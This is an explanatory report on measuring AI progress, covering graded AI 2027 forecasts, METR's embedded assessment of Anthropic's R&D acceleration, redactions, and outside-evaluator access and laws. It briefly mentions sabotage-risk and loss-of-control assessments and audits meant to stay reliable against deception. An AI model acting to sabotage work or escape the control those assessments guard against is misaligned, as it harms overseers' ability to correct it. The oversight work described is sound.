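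The AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of how AI might develop. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares each quantity's actual change with the predicted change. For example, the project predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Across all the quantitative predictions, the project estimates that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

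That percentage depends on how the predictions are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the project weighted each category equally. Weighting each prediction equally instead gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%.

Where no official value exists, the project uses its own estimate. It guesses that no company has trained a model with substantially more computing power than GPT-4.5, but says its uncertainty is extremely wide. It also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, which made AI's contribution at the end of the year look further behind schedule, partly because the scenario had started from too high a value. The project is open about these choices, but it wrote the predictions, supplied some of the answers and graded the results.

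Loose wording can also make grading too generous. The State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the leading US labs "on a major leaderboard". It counted the prediction as correct because Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's web development ranking in July 2026, while noting that this was not an overall lead. The wording allows that reading, but many people would have taken the prediction to mean a general ranking.

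### Writing a question that can be resolved

Most of these problems have a remedy that the question writer can apply in advance. For a question about the best Cybench score, the rules might be:

| Issue | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The original 40 puzzles, in the version published in August 2024 |
| Systems | Any model released to the public by 31 December |
| Attempts | One per puzzle, averaged over repeated runs |
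| Accepted sources | Developers' system cards and named outside evaluators, recorded separately |
| Publication deadline | 31 March of the following year |
| Skipped puzzles | Report the lowest and highest possible scores, and resolve only if both give the same answer |
| No eligible score | Annul the question, or use an estimate from a method named in advance |
| Starting value | Ask the main evaluators for unpublicized results before the survey opens |
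| Resolver | Someone who has no forecast in the contest |

The rule on skipped puzzles works best when the possible answers are ranges. A score of 82% on 39 puzzles means a score between 80% and 82.5% on all 40. That is enough to settle whether the full score was between 75% and 85%, but not whether it was above 81%.

Annulling a question is the safest choice when there is no score at all. But if companies tend to withhold certain kinds of results, the remaining questions, and therefore forecasters' track records, will mostly cover benchmarks the companies like to report. An estimate allows the question to be resolved, but then people are partly forecasting what the method will produce. With typical errors of around ten points, a method like Pimpale and colleagues' could settle whether a model scored above 50% when the estimate is 85%, but not whether it scored above 80%.

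A question writer who suspects that companies will withhold results can ask both what the best published score will be and whether each leading developer will publish a Cybench score for its newest model by a given date. The second question can be resolved even if no company publishes a score, because the answer is then No.

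## Unreleased models and outside access to company data

AI companies have scores for models that nobody outside the company has tested. METR saw some of these scores in the autumn of 2026, when its staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of that conclusion.

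### The delay between training and release

The public record of a model usually begins only after the company has trained it, tested it, added safeguards and decided whether to sell it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. All three were still unreleased when METR published its report on 5 November, at least three months after Model 2 finished training. METR's list also includes a model from 2022 that never came out.

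A constant delay does little harm to a trend. If every model comes out four months after training, a chart of release dates runs four months late but has the right slope. A changing delay alters the slope. If capability rises by g points a year by training date, and the delay lengthens by k years for each year of training, then:

points gained per year, by release date = g / (1 + k)

Suppose capability rises by 14 points a year, and over two years of training the delay grows from two months to eight. k is then 0.25, and the public chart rises by only 11.2 points a year. If the delay instead shrinks from eight months to two, the chart rises by 18.7 points a year. Outsiders would see a slowdown in the first case and a speed-up in the second, although the company's progress was steady in both.

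Mixing release dates with training dates also causes errors. Suppose progress is steady and models are released three months after training ends. An analyst dates an older model by its release in October 2025 and a new internal one by the end of its training in October 2026. The chart puts them 12 months apart, but the company took 15 months to make the improvement, so progress looks 25% faster than it was. A trend that includes internal models should use the end of training as the date for every model.

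Companies can also get more out of a model than their customers can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in a comment quoted in the newsletter thezvi, says that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. The figure is rough, but such a gap means that a public score can understate what a company gets from a model it has already released.

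### What METR saw

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyze the data.

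Anthropic shared with METR benchmark scores for its internal models, training compute in many areas, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share. Two of its researchers met METR often, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR needed their expertise, but their involvement meant that the company's own staff helped prepare the evidence.

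Most METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

### AECI and the figure of 1.9

The main evidence METR could publish comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It works much like the public index but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks and unreleased models. METR compared how fast the AECI of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025:

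acceleration = points gained per year after the break / points gained per year before it

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made almost two years of its earlier progress in one year. Other versions of the calculation give different answers:

| Version | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest internal ones | 1.9 |
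| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 |
| METR's range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Allowing for a one-off jump at Claude Mythos | About 1.4 |

The 1.7 comes from the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure, 1.9, to adding new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The increase is small compared with the confidence interval, so it isn't strong evidence on its own that progress sped up further.

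The internal models matter more as evidence about the shape of the trend. The public models alone are consistent with a single jump in Anthropic's progress at Claude Mythos, with the usual pace before and after it. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast on recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems), the philosopher Toby Ord favours something close to this reading. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and Ord argues that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. After allowing for the jump, he estimates that progress sped up by a factor of about 1.4.

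With later models, Anthropic's progress should return to its old pace from a higher starting point if the acceleration was a one-off jump, or stay at the faster pace if it was a lasting speed-up. The newsletter thezvi argues that the new internal models rule out the one-off jump. That seems too strong, since Anthropic finished training all three within about four months, which is too short a period to establish a rate of progress. But the new models do make it harder to attribute the whole acceleration to Mythos.

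The estimate also depends on where the analyst puts the break, even when the data are the same. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, and then a new model scores 5 points above that line. If the break is a year before the new model, the index gains 15 points in that year, which is 1.5 times the old rate. If the break is three months before it, the index gains 7.5 points in those three months, or 30 points a year, which is three times the old rate.

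Something similar happened when Anthropic first reported the trend, in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 to 4.3 times, depending on the break date. Mythos Preview was then the newest model, so it strongly influenced the second slope when the break was set late. By October 2026 there were more models and a full year of data after the break, which should have made the estimate steadier. But an analyst who picks October 2025 as the break after seeing the data has chosen a date that already looks like a turning point, and a standard confidence interval doesn't account for that choice.

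METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to how much the choice of analysis affects the result. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that almost every version of the analysis METR tried came out at around two, so 1.1 is probably an outlier.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers' models is harder to dismiss. One explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. Suppose the best models improve by 14 points a year and a company starts 5 points behind them. If it catches up in a year, it gains 19 points, which is 1.36 times the frontier's pace, even though the frontier hasn't sped up. METR also suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', which would distort a comparison between them. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but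 says he ended up convinced. She doesn't describe his method, so his conclusion adds only a little support to METR's.

 

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

The AECI can show that progress got faster, but not why. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls that guess very uncertain. On a simple reading, a pace of 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, of which AI would have contributed about 0.7. Without AI's help, Anthropic would then have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate. If the true pace is 1.3 times the old rate, AI's contribution would be about 0.24.

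METR is confident that Anthropic didn't speed up by scaling its training compute faster. The company uses more compute than before, but its compute was already growing in the earlier period, so compute could explain faster progress only if that growth had accelerated. This makes the result more surprising. If half of the earlier progress came from growing compute, and that half continued at the same pace, everything else would have had to contribute 2.8 times as much as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

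"Everything else" includes people, data and research breakthroughs as well as AI. METR thinks such factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. According to Rodriguez, they may have started it but can't explain why it lasted. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano are more sceptical. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam cites their finding that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR has publicly ruled out only one of those inputs, so the two accounts don't directly contradict each other.

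Staff testimony points towards AI but is weak evidence. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers very little weight because people answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. If a researcher writes code 12 times as fast but still waits a week for an experiment to finish, the project may hardly speed up.

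Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which grades its research work from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, at AL4 Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human oversight. The share of work at that level rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The rise fits METR's account, but Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to rate work done by AI. The share of tasks AI leads also doesn't measure how much it contributes to progress, since it may lead the routine tasks first.

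Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that there are some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon become more important. METR found no bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that seemed likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in that finding.

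### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't already public. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had redacted material, and disclose whether its findings depended on that material. Many of the findings did depend on it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

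Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its progress.

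Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. He points out that OpenAI has published much more detailed data on how its models perform in real research. The newsletter thezvi praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation but calls on Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

McCandlish's argument is strongest for research methods, which rivals could copy, and weaker for summary figures. OpenAI has published how often its agents succeed at tasks of different lengths, and it's hard to see how a similar table from Anthropic would help anyone train a better model. But it would let outsiders compare the AECI with results on ordinary work.

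The redactions also affect how much weight to give objections such as Ord's. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the index wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. If so, a flaw in the AECI trend weakens METR's conclusion less than it seems to. But readers can't check the stronger evidence, and METR says that even the people who saw it could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The public has to trust that METR weighed it well, particularly for the 80% estimate and the finding about bottlenecks.

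Once Anthropic releases the internal models, or closely related ones, independent evaluators can run them on public benchmarks to check whether they are as far above the old trend as the AECI implies. Those results won't establish what caused the acceleration, though.

An earlier Anthropic report shows how the public and private versions of a report can differ. Anthropic's threshold for stronger precautions is the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. There, Anthropic also gave a central estimate just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true value could plausibly exceed two.

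METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, but the uncertainty is so large that "about two" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold. It based this partly on what it expects from its next models.

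### Naam's case from real work

Naam objects to judging progress by benchmarks at all. OpenAI and Google have both published their models' success rates on real internal tasks, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. From these data, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the tools the AI used.

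According to Naam, converting the models' ECI scores into METR-style time horizons gives about 6 hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure, and about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

Known differences between the two kinds of task could account for most of the gap in length. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers on tasks involving METR's own software, and company researchers are more like the maintainers than the contractors. Naam allows for a difference of up to ten times, which leaves a gap of three or four times.

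Messiness could account for the rest. In METR's original study, each extra point of messiness lowered success rates by about 8 percentage points, so two extra points would reduce an 80% success rate to about 64%. With the shallow curves METR fits (β of about 0.4), that drop shortens the 80% horizon about fourfold. Multiplying the two effects gives a gap of roughly 20 to 70 times, which includes both of Naam's figures. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a gap of 30 or 40 times could arise even if the benchmark scores are correct.

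Naam's claim about growth is more damaging. With a fixed gap between benchmarks and real work, both horizons would still double in the same time. If real-world horizons are doubling more slowly, benchmark trends overstate how fast AI is becoming useful. But June to October is only four months, about one doubling on the benchmark trend, and a modest change in the mix of tasks could hide that. Researchers may well give models harder work as the models improve, in which case success rates at a given task length would rise slowly even though the models were getting much better.

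### How both findings could hold

METR's figure of 1.9 measures how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores are improving, while Naam estimates how long a task AI at OpenAI and Google can do reliably without help. Naam uses little Anthropic data because Anthropic has published little. Anthropic could be speeding up while its rivals are not, or all three companies could be making fast progress on well-specified tasks and slower progress on messy ones.

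AI can also speed up research without being reliable on long tasks. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." If Claude turned an idea into a working experiment only 30% of the time, ten ideas would still produce about three working experiments, and a person could discard the failures. That success rate would appear as poor performance in Naam's data, but using Claude this way could save the researcher weeks.

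METR acknowledges that the AECI may exaggerate progress because it focuses on easily verified tasks, but adds that its growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where improvement in benchmark scores hasn't sped up much even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems. These points only partly answer Naam, because they concern a few remarkable results and his data cover everyday work. A direct reply would need success rates on the same kinds of internal task over a longer period, preferably from Anthropic as well.

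### Forms of outside access

METR has published the most in-depth outside assessment of a single company's progress, but evaluators can get inside information in several other ways.

The most limited form of outside access is to review a report that the company has written. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts. Reviewers can still disagree with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to a staff survey's small sample and broad questions, and thought the report overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. But the company decides which questions its report addresses. The February report also relied heavily on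 non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

METR's Frontier Risk Report assesses whole companies, so it includes internal models, which a review of one released model can miss. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each participating company and to combine the results into a public report on the industry. METR published the first report in May 2026, covering February and March. Putting several companies in one report also makes it easier to notice when one of them shares less than the others, though each company still has to agree to take part.

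Embedded evaluators get the closest access. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026 as part of its call to slow frontier AI development, separately from the acceleration assessment. By mid-October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

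Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings under this arrangement. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them without revealing what they cover. These terms are better for readers than those for the acceleration assessment, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. Whether they lead to fuller reports depends on how narrowly Anthropic redacts in practice.

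Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the third tier and has more access than other evaluators. Reuters also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that experts worry about companies choosing their own evaluators.

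*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more formal scheme with four levels of assurance, from audits of a particular system over a limited period to continuous checks that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use the level to judge how strong a conclusion an audit can support. METR's acceleration assessment, for instance, examined Anthropic's data in depth, but it falls well short of the top level because it lasted 11 weeks and relied on the company to supply the figures.

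### What the law requires

Most of this access is voluntary. The laws that apply to frontier developers focus on risk and don't require them to publish a standard set of capability scores.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models. They must also keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The documentation goes to the regulator, not the public, so the Act can inform officials without adding any evaluation results to the public record.

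California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets but must describe and justify the redactions as far as the concerns behind them allow. It doesn't have to publish a report on models it uses only internally. For those, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and these summaries aren't public.

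New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach in many respects.
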